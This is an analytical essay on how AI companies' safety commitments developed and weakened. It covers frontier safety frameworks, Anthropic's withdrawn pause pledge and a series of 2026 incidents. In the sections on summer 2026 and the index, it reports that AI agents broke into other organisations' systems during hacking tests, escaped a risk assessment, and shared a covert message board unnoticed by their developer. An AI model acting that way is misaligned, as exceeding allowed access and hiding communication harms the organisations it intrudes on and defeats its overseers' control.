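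For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all of the almost 1,900 NeurIPS 2020 papers. They found that authors' engagement varied a great deal. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample closely in 2021 and also found large differences in how specific authors were about possible harms and how certain they claimed to be. That year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with questions about harm in a general checklist. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that such rules need better incentives and clearer guidance.

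The requirement reached thousands of people who had never attended a meeting about AI risk. But authors could write two vague sentences without consequence, much as makers of nanomaterials could ignore a voluntary reporting scheme. Neither study could measure whether anyone changed a research plan.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies' own written policies, called frontier safety frameworks, went further by linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards they require. If tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the framework might require the company to protect the model better against theft and misuse before releasing it, or even before training a stronger one.

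Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It named its levels after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, so some of the containment thinking of the 1970s did reach AI. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs by early 2025.

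These frameworks are the best evidence that early discussion of AI had a lasting effect. Safety researchers worked out the scheme, companies adopted it before any serious incident, and, as GovAI notes, laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on it. Anthropic also applied its policy when it had a product to sell, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But that month it also narrowed the policy's requirements for protecting models from theft by insiders.

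Not all the companies kept the Seoul promise. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates company practices, found that Z.ai, a Chinese company that had signed as Zhipu, had not published a framework. It also advised the French signatory Mistral to publish a full one.

### The resignations of 2024

OpenAI announced in July 2023 that a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike would work on controlling systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Ten months later both men resigned. Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power, even though they were for much less than the promised share.

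Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 and gave up shares in the company rather than sign an agreement not to criticise it. After reporters revealed these agreements, OpenAI released former staff from them. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left.

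OpenAI did not keep its written promise when computing power was short. The norm survived, since people resigned over it and California's 2025 law included protection for AI employees who report serious dangers. But Leike moved to Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own company, so OpenAI lost the people most likely to object the next time. Li and colleagues found a similar sorting of staff in their study of company culture.

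### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its policy and withdrew the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a simple trigger under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

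Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a lesson from more than two years of experience. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires published risk reports and provides for outside review of them, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. These additions could make the company easier to check. However, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers think Anthropic broke its word. He asks why any other company should make such a promise if the company best known for caution cannot keep one.

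Collingridge might have approved of this policy because it is easy to correct. The changelog in the July 2026 edition lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them between late February and early July 2026. But people make a pledge so that it will bind them when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic removed the pledge because of competitive pressure, which was also why the pledge was needed, since a company without that pressure would have little reason to promise not to rush.

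The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile endorsed having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

### The summer of 2026

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In 2026 several companies disclosed that agents had got into other organisations' computers, usually during tests of the agents' hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main disclosures, and the table shows them alongside what the companies did next.

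| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Discloses that its models got into three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | Discloses that a model got into another company |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a pause in some training |
| 18 September | Google | Discloses that a model got into three companies in May |
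| Late September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models and halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

In August, OpenAI also moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that only part of the training stopped. The second pause followed the discovery that agents had been probing government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Insider's Russian news report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, gives the date training resumed.

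OpenAI said it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor 50 days after halting that model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company solved the problem in that time or decided that the new model was safe enough.

### "Pacing the frontier"

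In July 2026 an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked people to prepare for the possibility of slowing the most advanced AI work. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how the debate changed as people learned more about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and the company noticed only after the attack.

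By September the letter's phrase had reached the heads of the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk replied, "Dario is right."

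The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei had repeated much of Coxon's diagnosis but had not committed the company to slowing down alone. The only step Anthropic would take by itself was to allow outside observation.

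On 30 November Anthropic went further, postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January and saying it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving models to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much cleverer than people AI systems should become.

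Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer, questions whether the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough. It had released new models on 9 November, so the delay cost it no current sales. The post also gives the best reason to believe the delay is real, which is that Anthropic had already mentioned it on 26 October in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

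In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the essay but thinks it asks for far too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America was serious.

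### What outside ratings and surveys can measure

Announcements are weak evidence of how carefully people work day to day. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed outside assessment. For its July 2026 edition, seven AI researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, or C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The other six averaged 0.75. The founders of the three leading companies talked about the dangers from the beginning, so this ranking is what one would expect if early discussion builds habits. But xAI scored only 0.65, an F, although Musk had paid for the first large round of safety grants. Even the leaders scored no higher than D+ for their preparations against a loss of human control and similar catastrophes.

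The index gives companies some credit for what they say, including for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence and answering the institute's own survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and that Mistral considers the method unsuited to the way it develops models. The reviewers include David Krueger, who initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round, although he did not grade the companies.

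eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Its report ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and two weeks after publication OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a risk assessment. The reviewers had judged the range of OpenAI's tests, not whether they were secure.

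The index is more useful for following the same companies over time. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight of the nine companies. By July 2026, four of those eight had lower grades, three had the same grade and only Meta had a higher one. These changes do not suggest that the industry's safety habits were steadily improving before the incidents.

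Surveys of researchers' opinions are more encouraging. In 2016, 49% of the machine-learning researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey thought society should give AI safety research more priority. The figure was 70% in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Only about 15% of those invited took part in the later survey, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented, and opinions about society's priorities are weak evidence of how people act when a release is due.

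No AI company seems to have published a staff survey like the one that covered 63 American nuclear sites. Reporters' interviews are the main substitute. According to Exame, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones. People who speak to reporters are not a representative sample, and contented employees have less reason to talk to them.

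### Were companies prepared or provoked?

One reading is that decades of discussion meant that people, words and policies were ready when the incidents came. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, already existed, and it published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In October 2026 it also agreed to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. After the Morris worm of 1988, by contrast, the government first had to create a response team. Amodei could explain his fear of recursive self-improvement in a few lines because researchers had been discussing the idea since Good's paper.

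Some caution also came before the incidents. Anthropic finished its Mythos model early in 2026 and in April gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later claim that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead by holding the model back until June. Only the company can know how large that lead was, but it would have earned money immediately by selling the model more widely.

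The other reading is that companies changed their conduct only when incidents and publicity forced them to. They weakened their promises to pause in the months before July 2026 and paused afterwards. When two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring before the attack, their superiors gave them a schedule instead. Earlier warnings were about the whole field, while the July disclosures named a company, and the studies of fines and software flaws suggest that firms respond mostly to publicity that names them.

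Amodei's September essay contains evidence for both readings. He wants to slow down because of the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and says that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it. In November he insisted that no incident had caused the training delay. Both statements can be true, since a company may act on another company's accident, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

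He also argues that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so studying their motives would have been like learning psychology from bacteria. This is the dilemma of control again, and it is a reasonable argument about studying models but a less convincing one about the incidents that followed. Computer scientists had known since the 1970s that test systems need isolation and that users will attack them, and companies could have used six months in 2023 to build more secure environments for testing their models.

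### Did the warnings feed the race?

The charge that warnings drew talent and money into a race is better supported in AI than in most fields, because some of the people in the race have said so. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called MIRI who was known for warning about superintelligent machines, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as people across most tasks.) Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the details fit other evidence. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference on superintelligence that Yudkowsky's organisation ran, and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic because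 he worried about AI.

Amodei's strategy works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but he concedes part of the point by admitting that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that rivals therefore have to match Anthropic's models as well as its safety practices, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

Other causes contributed too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and they were trying to improve translation, not to prevent a catastrophe. The largest investments came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and investors could see that it was popular. Someone would probably have built such systems without Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but perhaps later and with fewer companies competing. The warnings plausibly brought at least two well-funded competitors into the field,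 and nobody knows whether that sped up AI by months or years. Those two companies also wrote the first frontier safety frameworks, so without the warnings the race might have been slower but had fewer rules.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Staffing records would be the most useful evidence. If early discussion prepared the companies, the number of people working on security, monitoring and safety should have risen along with the models' abilities before July 2026. If the companies were instead reacting to the incidents, the number should have stayed flat and then jumped. Anthropic's transfer of dozens of engineers looks like a jump, but nobody outside the company knows how many people were doing this work before. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could find out, and Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not remove their findings merely because they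 are unfavourable.

Companies differed in how quickly they examined themselves after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported its own break-ins nine days later. Meta, whose founders had no history of warning about AI, took 15 days. Google, which owns DeepMind, took 59 days and reported only after the Wall Street Journal had asked. Anthropic's speed supports the view that early discussion matters, while Google's slowness counts against it, though DeepMind is one part of a much larger company. The comparison includes no reports from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which may mean that their agents made no break-ins or that nobody checked.

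To test the claim that warnings about AI drew people into the race to build it, historians would need the private papers of founders and investors from before 2015. The claim is right if people with no interest in AI decided to build it after reading that it might be dangerously powerful. If they were already planning AI companies and adopted the language of safety to attract staff, the warnings changed how the companies advertised themselves more than they changed the race. Altman's 2015 email supports the first account for OpenAI, and court cases may reveal more such documents.

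The coming months will test how long the new caution lasts. In January 2027, Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin training, while its shareholders watch and OpenAI already sells newer models. If Anthropic delays again without a new incident, and evaluators confirm the delay, it would be hard to explain as a response to bad publicity. If it starts on time, outsiders will learn much less unless the evaluators publish what the six weeks achieved.
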